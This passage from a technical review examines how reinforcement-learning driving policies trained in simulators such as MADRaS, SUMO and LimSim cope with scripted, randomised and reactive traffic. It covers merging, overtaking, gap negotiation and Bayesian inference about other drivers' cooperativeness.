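Experiment 5 is the only one in which the learning car drives among moving scripted traffic. Santara and colleagues took Aalborg, one of the narrowest tracks in TORCS, and halved its width to 5 m. The traffic cars, all DriveAndParkAgents, start ahead of the learning car, drive at 50 km/h to parking places on alternate sides of the road, and stop there. The learning car has to pass them all without colliding or leaving the track, which forces it to steer both left and right.

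The parked cars in Experiment 6 leave little room to pass. The cars are about 1.95 m wide, so one parked at the edge of a 5 m track leaves just over 3 m, and a learning car of the same width would have about 1.1 m to spare. Parking places are at least 10 m apart. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in 0.7 seconds, enough time for about seven decisions.

In each episode, MADRaS shifts every parking place at random within an area 5 m long and 0.25 m wide. During training, it also uses either four or five traffic cars with equal probability, so the learning car starts equally often in the left and right halves of the track.

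The reward has seven parts:

| Part | Weight |
|---|---|
| Progress at each step, up to the target speed of 50 km/h | +1 |
| Average speed, on completing a lap | +1 |
| Overtaking a traffic car | +5 |
| Overtaking all of them | +100 |
| Collision | −10 |
| Turning backwards | −10 |
| Angular acceleration, which discourages swerving | −1 |

A collision also ends the episode, so the car loses any reward it could still have earned, but the reward scheme still favours trying to pass. Ignoring the small rewards for progress, a car behind the last parked car earns 105 if it gets past and loses 10 if it crashes. Trying is therefore better than standing still until time runs out if the chance of success is above 10/115, or about 9 per cent. In the earlier merging game, where waiting also earned a reward, the car needed a chance of about 95 per cent before going was worthwhile. Here, a car that waits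 gains nothing, because the parked car never moves off. The learning car can still do better by slowing down and steering carefully, but it has no reason to learn to give way.

Most of the overtaking probably happens after the traffic has parked, because the learning car and the traffic cars have the same target speed. The learning car may not be able to tell a moving car from a parked one. It observes other cars through a TORCS sensor that, as Kaushik and colleagues describe it, gives 36 distances in different directions and no speeds. The policy is a simple network without memory, so it can't compare one reading with the next.

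After training, the learning car succeeded in most episodes, even with more traffic than it had trained with:

| Traffic cars | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success (%) | 99.5 | 98.1 | 95.5 | 96.0 | 95.5 | 95.7 | 92.8 |

Santara and colleagues base each result on at least 100 episodes. With 100 episodes, chance would typically shift a rate of 95 per cent by about two points, so the small differences between five and eight cars mean little. The fall from 99.5 to 92.8 per cent is harder to attribute to chance.

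That fall may come only from having more cars to pass. With five cars, a success rate of 95.5 per cent corresponds to a failure rate of about 0.9 per cent per car. At that rate, the car would get past nine cars 92 per cent of the time. The same calculation from the four-car result predicts 96 per cent, and the measured 92.8 per cent lies between the two. Nine cars therefore seem to make the course longer without making each pass much harder. This is good evidence that the car can repeat a learned manoeuvre, but it gives little indication of how the car would handle a different kind of driver.

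In a second version of the experiment, with two or three traffic cars, Santara and colleagues tracked how episodes ended. As training progressed, the learning car collided or left the track less often and finished in front more often.

### Experiment 6: taking turns at a gap

In Experiment 6, two parked cars form the obstruction, and two learning cars have to pass through the gap between them one at a time. At each step, each learning car observes the other's previous action. They can succeed only if one slows down or stops while the other goes through.

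The reward has no term for cooperation. Each car receives reward for its own progress and average speed. The penalties are the same as in Experiment 5, except that the weight on swerving is 5 instead of 1. A car that lets the other through loses some progress, but a collision carries a penalty of 10 and ends the episode. As in the merging game with two learners, either car could give way, and the reward doesn't specify which one should.

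For the first 240 training iterations, the parked cars stood 30 to 40 m away, with a gap of 2.76 to 4.06 m between them. For the last 60, they stood 30 to 35 m away, with a gap of 2.76 to 3.46 m.

The two learning cars are 1.95 m and 1.94 m wide, or 3.89 m together, so both could fit side by side through the widest gaps in the first stage, with at most 17 cm to spare in total. The second stage removed those gaps, and a single car then had about 0.8 to 1.5 m to spare.

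Both cars got through in 83.3 per cent of test episodes. Santara and colleagues report 100 episodes, which can't produce that percentage, so the actual number was probably different. They don't break down the failures, which could have been collisions between the learning cars, collisions with the parked cars or episodes that ran out of time.

They also don't report a run without the shared actions or one without the easier first stage, so the contribution of each is unknown. They didn't pair either car with one it hadn't trained with, so it's unclear whether the two learned a general way of taking turns or only a routine that works between them, such as one particular car always going first.

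### The missing comparison

In their two experiments with traffic, Santara and colleagues used only two classes of traffic car, those that drive and then park and those that are parked from the start. They report no results for the other four classes. A car trained in Experiment 5 might overfit to this scripted traffic and cope badly with cars that stop and start again, because no stopped car moved off during its training.

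A search of works citing MADRaS, less thorough for 2025 and 2026, found no study that varies the level of obstruction, and one later study that trains cars in the simulator. *A New Approach to Training Multiple Cooperative Agents for Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Li and Jin, 2022) trained teams of three and four cars to drive round a track together, with a shared policy and no scripted traffic. The three-car team averaged 195 collisions per round and the four-car team averaged one. The four-car team also had 30,000 steps of preliminary training instead of 20,000, so the result does not show that extra traffic made the cars more careful.

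Researchers have since built other simulators. *MetaDrive* (2021), which introduced one of them, compares existing simulators and does not mark MADRaS as actively maintained. The MADRaS project page, however, describes it as under active development, with the code for several learning cars in a separate development branch.

The missing test could follow the design of Experiment 2, which varied the vehicle instead of the traffic. Santara and colleagues trained one policy to drive a stock car, one to drive a buggy and one to drive either, chosen at random in each episode. They then tested all three policies on five other vehicles. The policy trained on both covered 48 per cent of a lap on average, compared with 30 per cent for the stock-car policy and 20 per cent for the buggy policy. But on two of the five vehicles, one of the specialised policies covered much more of a lap than the mixed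 one, with 77 per cent against 30 on one vehicle and 92 against 55 on the other.

The same design would work for obstruction. One agent could train among parked cars, another among cars that stop at random and a third among both, with the same road, reward and number of traffic cars. Testing all three agents in each kind of traffic, and among cars that change lanes at random, would separate the effect of the other cars' behaviour from that of their number.

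## What a learner picks up from fixed and from varied traffic

Researchers using simulators other than MADRaS have compared what a car learns from different kinds of traffic. Many wanted to check the common worry that a car trained in scripted traffic comes to depend on the script and drives badly in other traffic.

### Why scripted traffic might make brittle drivers

The worry rests on three premises:

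1. Training brings the car's policy close to a best response to the script.
2. Different scripts have different best responses.
3. Real drivers do not follow the script.

If all three are true, a high score in training is weak evidence of how the car would do on a real road. The merging game described earlier illustrates the risk. Where 99 per cent of drivers yield, going earns 8.9 per merge and waiting earns 4.98, so the car learns to go. If it still goes where only 80 per cent yield, it earns −12 per merge, when waiting would have earned 4.6.

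Each premise is open to objection. Training may stop short of a best response because time is limited and the car tries many actions that a best response would leave out. Those actions might teach it to cope with situations that the script rarely produces. Distelzweig and colleagues tested a self-play policy at intervals during 100 billion steps of training. It caused almost no collisions among copies of itself at any point, but about ten times as many among IDM cars, with no steady improvement. In that case, neither shorter nor longer training removed the dependence on familiar traffic.

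Two scripts can also share a best response. In the merging game, the car should go whenever more than 95.4 per cent of drivers yield, so its best choice stays the same if the share falls from 99 to 96 per cent. Yan and Liu found something similar in a simulated motorway merge. They trained one policy among IDM cars and another jointly with the cars around it. The IDM-trained policy had no collisions in 500 test merges among IDM cars, and none in 500 among the jointly trained cars. Both policies had trained among cars that react. Among cars that held a constant speed whatever happened, both collided in about 3 per cent of merges, with an average of 15.6 collisions in 500 for the IDM-trained policy and 15.4 for the jointly trained one.

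The harm done when real drivers depart from the script depends on how they depart from it. In the merging game, too much caution does far less harm than too much confidence, so a designer can make the scripted traffic harsher than real traffic and accept a somewhat slower car.

### Tang's zipper merge

*Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play* (Tang, 2019) tested the argument on a zipper merge, a short stretch of road where two streams of traffic meet and many cars have to swap lanes. Tang traced the lanes from a satellite image of a real road. Each car starts at one of three places and must reach one of three destinations, both chosen at random, with up to ten other cars around it.

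The learning car controls its steering, acceleration and turn signal. It observes an overhead picture of the scene and a list of 76 numbers, which includes the position, speed and signals of the eight nearest cars. It gains 100 points for reaching the destination, and loses 500 for a collision and 250 for leaving the road. Smaller rewards and penalties encourage speed and discourage needless signalling, jerky steering and drifting from the centre of the lane.

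If we ignore the smaller terms, a car that can either attempt the merge or stand still should attempt it when its chance of avoiding a crash is above 500/600, or about 83 per cent. A beginner would rarely have a chance that high. Tang started the collision penalty at 100 and raised it to 500 over the first 1,000 updates, so at first attempting the merge was worthwhile whenever that chance was above 50 per cent.

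The scripted cars follow the IDM and change lanes when they find a large enough gap. Their desired speeds range from 10 to 20 m/s and their accelerations vary too, so even the simplest traffic in the experiment is not uniform.

Tang trained the policy in three stages. In the first, all the other cars were scripted. In the later stages, Tang mixed in cars driven by policies from earlier stages and by the current policy itself. This produced four populations:

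| Population | Scripted cars | Stage 1 policy | Stage 2 policy | Stage 3 policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | – | – | – |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | – | – |
| 3 | 30% | 30% | 40% | – |
| 4 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

Stage 1 used population 1, stage 2 used population 3 and stage 3 used population 4. Population 2 served only for testing. Each cell in the next table gives the percentage of successful merges in 250 trials, with the percentage of collisions in brackets:

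| Car tested | Population 1 | Population 2 | Population 3 | Population 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted car | 62.8 (0.8) | – | – | – |
| Stage 1 policy | 94.8 (4.0) | 77.2 (12.4) | – | – |
| Stage 2 policy | 96.0 (3.6) | 91.2 (4.4) | 95.2 (3.2) | – |
| Stage 3 policy | 93.2 (6.0) | 94.8 (4.8) | 95.2 (4.4) | 98.2 (1.4) |

The stage 1 policy succeeded in 94.8 per cent of merges among the scripted cars. When copies of the policy replaced half of those cars, its success rate fell to 77.2 per cent and its collision rate tripled. The fall is far too large to be due to chance. The later policies succeeded in more than 90 per cent of merges in the same traffic, so the new traffic was not simply too hard.

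Tang offers an explanation that fits the merging game. If scripted cars tend to brake suddenly and yield to anyone who merges, a policy can do well by being "ultra aggressive", but that habit becomes dangerous among cars that don't always yield. Pushing in and crashing is only part of what went wrong, though, because collisions account for a little under half of the drop in successes. Other failures, such as leaving the road or running out of time, rose from 1.2 to 10.4 per cent.

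The improvement from 63 to 98 per cent in Tang's abstract compares results from different traffic. The 63 per cent is for a scripted car among other scripted cars, and the 98 per cent is for the final policy in population 4. In population 2, where a direct comparison is possible, success rose from 77.2 per cent for the stage 1 policy to 94.8 per cent for the stage 3 policy. Among scripted cars, success did not improve. It was 94.8 per cent for the stage 1 policy and 93.2 per cent for the stage 3 policy, a difference small enough to be chance. One reason may be that there was little left to gain, since scripted cars were to blame for most of their collisions with learned ones, as Tang noticed.

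The stage 1 policy in population 2 was the only learned policy tested among a kind of driver it had not trained with, and it had the lowest success rate of any learned policy. By the end of stage 3, the final policy had trained with every kind of driver in its tests. Its 98.2 per cent success rate came in the population with the most copies of itself, so it may have adapted to its own behaviour much as the stage 1 policy adapted to the script. Testing the stage 2 policy in population 4 would have shown whether mixed training helps with a new kind of driver, but Tang reports no such test.

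### Drawing the drivers at random

A cheaper way to vary traffic is behaviour randomisation, in which the simulator draws the traffic cars' driving parameters anew in each episode. Write θ for the parameters, σ_θ for the script they produce, D for the distribution they come from and J(π, σ_θ) for the average return of policy π in that traffic. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

E_{θ∼D} [ J(π, σ_θ) ]

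which is the return averaged over all the kinds of traffic that D can produce. The result is still a best response, but to the whole mixture.

Suppose 99 per cent of drivers yield in half the training episodes of the merging game and 80 per cent yield in the other half, and the car can't tell which kind of episode it is in. Overall, 89.5 per cent of drivers yield, so going earns −1.55 on average and waiting earns 4.79, and the car learns to wait. Waiting earns 3.92 less per merge than going would in the friendlier traffic, and 16.6 more in the other.

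Variety has no such effect if difficult traffic is too rare. When more than about 81 per cent of episodes have the friendlier drivers, going earns more on average, and the car learns to push in as it would without randomisation. The choice of D therefore matters as much as the decision to randomise.

Lin and colleagues tried behaviour randomisation in SUMO on two tasks, merging from a slip road and overtaking on a two-lane motorway. They varied seven settings:

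| Setting | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration exponent δ | 4 | 3.5 to 4.5 |
| Time gap T (s) | 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Maximum acceleration (m/s²) | 2.6 | 1.8 to 3.4 |
| Maximum braking (m/s²) | 4.5 | 3.5 to 5.5 |
| Top speed (m/s) | 8.33 | 7.33 to 9.33 |
| lcSpeedGain, eagerness to change lanes for speed | 1 | 0 to 100 |
| lcAssertive, willingness to accept small gaps | 1 | 1 to 5 |

Each car gets its own values when it enters the road. The values follow a bell curve centred on the middle of the range, with a standard deviation of one sixth of the range, so extreme drivers are rare.

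Randomising the first five settings leaves the average driver unchanged, because the middle of each range is also the default. Randomising the two lane-changing settings, however, raises the average lcSpeedGain from 1 to 50 and the average lcAssertive from 1 to 3. On the motorway, the randomised traffic is therefore more varied than the default traffic and also changes lanes much more readily, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The merging task is a cleaner test of variety if the lane-changing settings matter little there. Lin and colleagues leave both out when they test how much each setting matters for merging.

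Lin and colleagues also used a third kind of traffic, from a simulator called LimSim, which they consider closer to real driving. Cars near the learning car choose a new path every half second, comparing possible paths by smoothness, speed and risk of collision. They trained one policy in each kind of traffic and tested all three policies in all three kinds, for 1,000 episodes each. An episode counts as a success if it ends without a collision.

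| Task | Tested in | Trained in default traffic | Trained in LimSim | Trained in randomised traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | Default | 98.5% | 76.4% | 91.6% |
| Merging | LimSim | 95.2% | 97.5% | 98.2% |
| Merging | Randomised | 56.0% | 66.7% | 99.3% |
| Motorway | Default | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Motorway | LimSim | 98.9% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Motorway | Randomised | 80.4% | 89.0% | 99.4% |

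The fall from 98.5 to 56.0 per cent in merging is surprisingly large for how little the drivers varied. About two thirds had a top speed within 0.33 m/s of the default. But the top speeds of two drivers typically differ by about 0.5 m/s, and in the 12 seconds or so that a car takes to cover the last 100 m before the merge, the gap between them can grow or shrink by 6 m, more than the length of a car. Default drivers all have the same top speed, so the policy may have learned to rely on gaps staying the same size.

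Lin and colleagues' ablation, which left one setting at a time out of the randomisation, supports this explanation. The policy trained with a fixed top speed succeeded in only 65.0 per cent of merges in fully randomised traffic, while the policies trained with any other setting left out succeeded in at least 92.5 per cent. Because the test traffic also varied in speed, this mainly shows that a car needs practice with the variation it will meet. The importance of each setting is much less clear in LimSim traffic, where the same policies scored between 93.7 and 97.7 per cent and a policy trained without randomisation scored 95.2 per cent.

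In default traffic, the policy trained with randomisation succeeded in 91.6 per cent of merges, about seven points fewer than the policy trained without it. All the drivers in default traffic are identical, which almost never happens in randomised training, even though the default driver sits at the centre of the randomised range.

The randomised policy seems to have a second drawback. In LimSim merges, it crashed less often than the default policy but earned a lower average reward, −0.0069 against 0.0029. Besides crashes, the reward penalises stopping, jerky driving, merging too close to another car and making the car behind brake. The randomised policy must have done worse on at least one of these, none of which the success rate measures.

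LimSim's greater realism did not make it a better training environment. The policy trained there fell from 97.5 per cent to 76.4 in default traffic and 66.7 in randomised traffic. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) similarly finds that a traffic model learned from data may score high on realism and still be a poor environment for training a policy.

Lin and colleagues then made the LimSim traffic denser. When they raised the motorway flow from 0.14 to 0.20 cars per second, the success rate of the policy trained in default traffic fell from 98.9 to 66.5 per cent. The policy trained in randomised traffic stayed at 99.8 per cent or above. In merging, the default policy's success rate fell less, from 95.9 to 91.9 per cent, and the randomised policy's stayed at about 98 per cent.

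This is good evidence that randomisation can help in traffic the car has not trained in. However, the test varied how dense the traffic was, not how hostile, and the LimSim cars weighed the risk of collision at every density. Some of the benefit may come from caution, since the randomised policy drove about 0.5 to 0.6 m/s slower on the motorway, depending on the density.

The randomised training traffic had a similar limit. Every driver in it followed the IDM, which brakes for whatever is directly ahead, and no parameter values in the ranges above produce a driver who ignores the learning car. A policy could do well across the whole range and still fail among constant-speed cars, which both of Yan and Liu's policies handled badly.

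### Mixing different kinds of driver

An experimenter can avoid that limit by mixing scripts that follow different rules. *DriveZero* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi, trained a driving system in scenes from recorded traffic. In half of the scenes, the other vehicles replayed their recorded paths and never reacted to the learner, while in the other half they followed the IDM and always reacted to it.

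It also included an obstructive script, which the Xiaomi team added because sudden braking by the car in front is rare in recordings. The simulator marks about 3 per cent of the vehicles ahead of the learning car as possible emergency brakers. Five times a second, each marked vehicle has a 5 per cent chance of braking at up to 10 m/s² until it stops. Nearly all the marked vehicles will brake this way during a 22-second episode.

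On a widely used set of test scenes, the resulting policy scored 95.2 out of 100 among replayed vehicles and 94.3 among IDM cars. It had trained in both kinds of traffic, so these scores don't measure how well it would drive in a third kind.

The Xiaomi team found that letting the policy drive some of the other vehicles during training brought little benefit on this benchmark. The team attributes this to the benchmark's use of IDM cars, since such a test does not reward a car for interacting more naturally. It still chose that form of training for its real-world system. Distelzweig and colleagues argue more generally that if researchers train and test with the IDM alone, a policy that has merely adapted to the IDM looks robust.

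### Tests among unfamiliar drivers

The effect of changing the other drivers between training and testing varies widely across recent studies. *CoPark* (2026) describes a parking policy trained by self-play. It parked successfully in 84.7 per cent of trials among IDM cars, 79.7 per cent among replayed cars and 80.4 per cent among copies of itself. It did worse among its copies than among IDM cars because the copies were also looking for spaces and competed for room in the aisles.

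Distelzweig and colleagues found a much larger effect in crowded street scenes. Their self-play policy caused a collision in 0.5 per cent of scenes when copies of it drove the other cars, in 4.0 per cent among IDM cars and in 21.2 per cent among replayed human drivers. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) also reports, among other failures, that policies trained for use in the Estonian city of Tartu relied too much on other vehicles cooperating.

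The figure for replayed drivers needs careful interpretation because a replayed car can't brake to avoid a collision. *AETHER* (2026) measured the effect by running four planners through the same scenes with replayed traffic and with reactive traffic. Collisions that were not the planner's fault fell from 195 to 9 in 656 episodes when the traffic could react. Almost all of the 195 were replayed cars hitting the planner's car from behind. Collisions that were the planner's fault rose from 113 to 139, which could be due to chance.

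Distelzweig and colleagues count only collisions that the tested car caused, and under their rules it is generally not at fault when another car hits it from behind. Their 21.2 per cent should therefore exclude most of the artefact that *AETHER* describes. The figure still includes cases where the policy moved into another car's path and a human driver in that car might have braked. Those cases show that the policy relies on others to yield, but they probably overstate how often this habit would end in a crash on a real road.

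Yan and Liu also tested their merging policies in traffic recorded on a US motorway. The policy trained among IDM cars collided in an average of 3.6 out of 100 merges, while the jointly trained policy had no collisions. The two had performed equally well among simulated cars that react, so tests in that traffic alone would not have revealed the difference.

Cautious traffic can be harder to cope with than aggressive traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues created aggressive, normal and cautious traffic from a single trained network by changing how much weight it gave to speed, comfort and safety. All five planners they tested scored lower among cautious cars than among aggressive ones. The self-play policy reached its goal in 79.3 per cent of scenes with aggressive traffic and 69.6 per cent with cautious traffic, and it also caused more collisions in the cautious traffic. The cautious cars drove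 slowly and yielded for a long time. In one scene, a cautious car waited at the entrance to a junction the whole time, which would hold up anyone behind it and makes it obstructive but not aggressive by the definitions used here.

*SIGN-MAPPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern in travel times. Its cars took 19.7 seconds to get through traffic dominated by aggressive drivers and 23.8 seconds when hesitant drivers dominated. But the same fixed policy completed every run in both, with collision rates below 0.4 per cent, which suggests that learned policies are not always brittle. Changing the amount of traffic had a much larger effect, raising the time from 15.2 to 44.7 seconds. The cars in this study exchanged their intentions by radio, which gave them help that an ordinary learning car lacks.

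*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) provides further evidence against a general rule. Its researchers worried that self-play might produce conventions that work only between cars from the same training run, so they tested their policies among replayed vehicles and alongside policies from separate runs. The gains from their method persisted in both tests.

Variety also seems to help when the training traffic is hostile. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) compares policies trained on hostile traffic of a fairly constant kind with one trained on traffic that ranged from mildly to severely hostile. The researchers tested the policies in hostile scenes that other methods had generated. A policy trained with one of those methods had the fewest collisions in that method's own scenes, as the brittleness argument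 predicts. Performance dropped more in other traffic for the policies trained on more constant traffic, and the policy trained across the range did best overall. Unlike Tang's final test, this one included traffic from outside the best policy's training. However, that policy also met its traffic in a planned order of difficulty, which may explain part of its advantage.

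## Reading other drivers and influencing them

A car that trains among many kinds of driver and cannot tell them apart has to use one compromise strategy for all of them. In the mixed merging game described earlier, that strategy was to wait, even for drivers who would have let the car in. The car can do better if it can identify the other driver's type during the drive or influence what that driver does.

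### A belief about the other driver

Suppose that 80 per cent of drivers on the main road yield and the rest block. The learning car can't see which kind it has met, so its initial belief, the probability that the other driver is a yielder, is 0.8. Based on that belief alone, the average reward is −12 for going and 4.6 for waiting, so the car waits.

Now let it watch the other car for a moment first. A yielder slows early with probability 0.9. A blocker does so with probability 0.1, perhaps because of a bend in the road. Bayes' rule turns the observation into a new belief:

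P(yielder | slows) = (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.72/0.74 ≈ 0.973

P(yielder | does not slow) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08/0.26 ≈ 0.308

Going is the better choice when the probability that the other driver is the type that yields is above 0.954. Seeing the other driver slow raises the probability above that threshold, so the car goes, which earns 7.03 on average. If the other driver doesn't slow, the car waits, which earns 3.62. The other driver slows in 74 per cent of merges, so the overall average is 6.14, compared with 4.6 if the car couldn't observe whether the other driver slows. A car that always knew the driver's type would earn 8.6.

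The extra reward comes with crashes, because in 2 per cent of merges a blocker happens to slow and the learning car drives into it. A car that always waits never crashes. If the crash penalty were 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would rise to 0.995 and the learning car would wait whatever it saw.

Weak evidence may not change what the car should do. The odds that the other driver is a yielder start at 4 to 1, and the car should go only if they are at least 20.6 to 1. Seeing the driver slow multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, to 36 to 1, which is enough. If yielders slowed with probability 0.8 and blockers with probability 0.2, the odds would reach only 16 to 1 and the car should still wait. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise them to 64 to 1, so a few more seconds of observation could justify going.

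### Merging with a hidden cooperation level

Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019) gave a learning car a belief of this kind in *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic*. In their simulation, 10 to 14 cars drive at about 5 m/s on a 150 m main road. Some gaps are shorter than 2 m, so the learning car often can't merge unless another driver makes room.

Each driver on the main road has a cooperation level c between 0 and 1. Let T_a be the time that driver needs to reach the merge point and T_b the time the learning car needs. If

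T_b < c × T_a

the driver treats the learning car as if it were already in front, and the IDM then makes the driver drop back. Otherwise the driver ignores it. A driver with c = 1 yields whenever the learning car would arrive first, and a driver with c = 0 never yields before the merge point. A driver with c = 0.5 who is six seconds away ignores a learning car four seconds away but makes room for one that is two and a half seconds away. The learning car can therefore sometimes get a driver to yield by speeding up.

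Bouton and colleagues keep the belief simple by considering only two possibilities for each driver, c = 1 and c = 0. Every half second, the program predicts the driver's position and speed under each possibility and compares both predictions with what the driver did. It allows for errors of about 1 m in position and 1 m/s in speed, because otherwise a single observation would be enough to decide between the two.

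For example, suppose a cooperative driver would brake at 2 m/s² and an uncooperative one would keep a constant speed. After half a second, the two predictions differ by 1 m/s in speed and 0.25 m in position. If the driver brakes exactly as predicted for a cooperative driver, the odds of cooperation grow by a factor of exp((1² + 0.25²)/2), or about 1.7. Starting from even odds, the belief that the driver is cooperative reaches 0.63 after one step and 0.93 after five steps (2.5 seconds).

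The policy receives these beliefs along with the positions and speeds of up to four nearby cars. It learns by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the return from each possible action and the car takes the one with the highest estimate. The reward is +1 for getting 50 m past the merge point and −1 for a collision. The discount factor is 0.95 per half-second step, so succeeding ten seconds later is worth 36 per cent as much.

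In 1,000 test merges, a policy without beliefs about other drivers' cooperation levels collided in 2 per cent, while the policy with them collided in about 0.6 per cent. A policy that could see the true levels did no better than the one with beliefs.

Bouton and colleagues also tested a planner that simulates many possible futures before each action. When given the drivers' true cooperation levels, it never collided, but it failed to finish within 50 seconds in a significant number of merges. When given a fixed assumption instead, it collided in far more than 1 per cent of merges, whether the assumption was that drivers were cooperative, uncooperative or in between. The version that assumed no cooperation was also the slowest and ran out of time most often.

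The learned policy's performance dropped much less than the planner's when neither was given the other drivers' cooperation levels. Bouton and colleagues suggest that the network learns to infer cooperation from positions and speeds alone. This is plausible because a driver who is making room has often already left a visible gap.

The belief has one unrealistic advantage in this test, because the program predicts the other drivers with the same formula that controls them. Real drivers don't follow such a formula, and some reason about what the merging car will do. A follow-up paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2020), addresses the second problem by training drivers at several levels of reasoning, each among drivers of lower levels.

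### Two cars in a narrow street

In *Learning to Robustly Negotiate Bi-Directional Lane Usage in High-Conflict Driving Scenarios*, Killing, Villaflor and Dolan (2021) put a learning policy in both cars. The cars approach each other on a simulated residential street where parked cars leave room for only one to pass, with occasional gaps to pull into. Neither has priority, and they can't communicate. Each has only simulated distance and radar sensors, whereas the two learning cars in MADRaS, which also had to take turns at a gap, each observed the other's last action.

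Every 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, a car chooses to drive on at 8 m/s, pull over to the right or stop where it is. When the cars are less than 80 m apart, the reward at each step is

[(1 − c) × own speed + c × other car's speed] / 10

where c is the car's cooperativeness, drawn at random between 0 and 0.5. Getting through earns 8 and running out of time costs 3. A collision costs the car's speed in metres per second, or 3 if that is more. On the scale of social value orientation, these drivers range from egoistic at 0° to prosocial at 45°, so none of them wants the other car to fail.

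Each car receives its own value of c as an input but not the other car's. During training, a separate network that evaluates the actions also receives the other car's cooperativeness, steering and acceleration. This makes the evaluations steadier, while the policy still has to choose actions without that information.

The policy has no memory, but Killing told Tech Briefs in an interview that it receives several recent observations at once, from which the network can implicitly estimate how cooperative the other driver is. Killing described the learned response as complementary, in that the car goes if the other car slows and waits if the other car keeps coming. A car in the merging game that watches for early slowing does the same.

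| Method | Successful passages (%) |
|---|---|
| Rule: pull over when the other car is within 90 m | 89.1 |
| Rule: head for the furthest gap the car can reach | 96.4 |
| Standard deep Q-learning | 97.3 |
| Killing and colleagues' method, among its own copies | 99.1 |
| The same method, against policies from other training runs | 99.1 |

These figures are for each learned policy at the level of cooperativeness where it did best. For one of the strongest policies, that level was 0.3, which is moderately selfish.

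The rules mostly failed when the parked cars gave both drivers the same options and both made the same choice. Under the learned policies, the two drivers usually chose differently. Killing and colleagues credit the policies' ability to observe small movements of the other car, although some randomness in the policies may also have helped. The project page, *High-Conflict Driving Scenarios*, shows the remaining failures, in which two very uncooperative cars both keep advancing or two very cooperative ones both hesitate.

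The policies from other training runs had learned by the same method with the same reward. Success against them shows that a policy doesn't depend on one familiar partner, but it is little evidence of how the policy would handle a different kind of driver. No people took part. *Reinforcement Learning based Negotiation-aware Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes a different system for narrow lanes, which its researchers also ran on a real car. In their comparison, the system finished sooner than a planner with a fixed prediction horizon, and they attribute this partly to less hesitation.

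### Learning by provoking a reaction

Sometimes watching isn't enough, because different drivers can behave identically until something disturbs them. An IDM car following the learning car at 20 m/s with a gap of about 42 m could have a desired speed of 25 m/s and a time gap of 1.5 seconds, or a desired speed of 35 m/s and a time gap of about 1.9 seconds. Both drivers settle at the same gap, so if the learning car drives steadily, it can't tell whether the driver behind would like to overtake.

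In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a simulated automated car tries to provoke a reaction from another driver to find out how fast that driver wants to go. Passive estimation provokes no reaction, so its estimate of the driver's desired speed is simply the automated car's own speed. If probing shows that the desired speed is above 23 m/s, the automated car heads for the widest gap in the next lane and slows down to block the other driver, who then changes lanes.

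Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, found that active probing greatly outperformed passive estimation. One of their cars inches forward at a junction to see whether the other driver will let it through. The researchers didn't program that behaviour. It follows from a reward for information, which in their related work from 2016 takes this form:

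reward = H(b_t) − H(b_{t+1}) + λ × reward for the driving task

H is the entropy of the belief b, a measure of uncertainty, and λ sets the weight of the task. In the merging game, a belief of 0.8 has an entropy of 0.72 bits. Watching for early slowing reduces this to 0.36 bits on average, although it rises to 0.89 if the driver doesn't slow. The weight λ matters because information can be useless for the task. The weaker signal described earlier also reduces entropy on average, but the car should wait whichever signal it sees.

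Probing inconveniences the other driver, because a car that brakes to see what the driver behind will do is obstructing traffic.

### Traffic that can't react and traffic that always brakes

A learning car can discover that its moves affect other drivers only if the simulated traffic reacts to it. Suppose it merges at 8 m/s, 7 m ahead of a car doing 12 m/s. If the other car is replaying a recording, it stays at 12 m/s and hits the learning car after 1.75 seconds, unless the learning car accelerates at more than about 1.1 m/s². The learning car therefore has reason to build up speed before merging or wait for a longer gap.

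If the other car follows the IDM with the normal settings given earlier, the formula gives a braking rate of more than 30 m/s², over three times that of an emergency stop. Even if the simulator limits braking to 8 m/s², the gap shrinks by only 1 m before the speeds match.

| Move by the learning car | Replayed traffic | IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting into a short gap | Ends in a collision unless the car matches speed quickly | Usually works, because the follower brakes |
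| Creeping forward on a slip road | Has no effect | Has no effect until the car is in the lane, unless the designer adds a rule for yielding |
| Braking suddenly | May end in a collision from behind | Usually safe, because the follower brakes |

Replayed traffic thus rewards careful merging, but it can also discourage the learning car from slowing down when another car is following, even where slowing would be sensible. This happens if the reward penalises every collision, including those from behind. IDM traffic has the opposite fault, because cutting in and braking hard appear to have almost no consequences.

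In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) argue that tests with cars that can't react give no meaningful measure of how well a controller interacts, and that simple models such as the IDM misrepresent human drivers. Neither kind of traffic shows how people would feel about the automated car's behaviour.

### Planning around people's reactions

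Cars that merely predict other drivers and stay out of their way tend to be defensive. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner that takes the other driver's reaction into account. It first estimates a reward function for human drivers from examples of their driving, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. For any plan u_R that the automated car might follow, it then predicts that the person will choose the best reply:

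u_H\*(u_R) = the human plan that maximises R_H(u_R, u_H)

The automated car chooses the plan that is best for itself once the person has replied:

u_R\* = the plan that maximises R_R(u_R, u_H\*(u_R))

Game theorists call this a leader–follower or Stackelberg game. The leader gains because it chooses first and the follower has to adapt.

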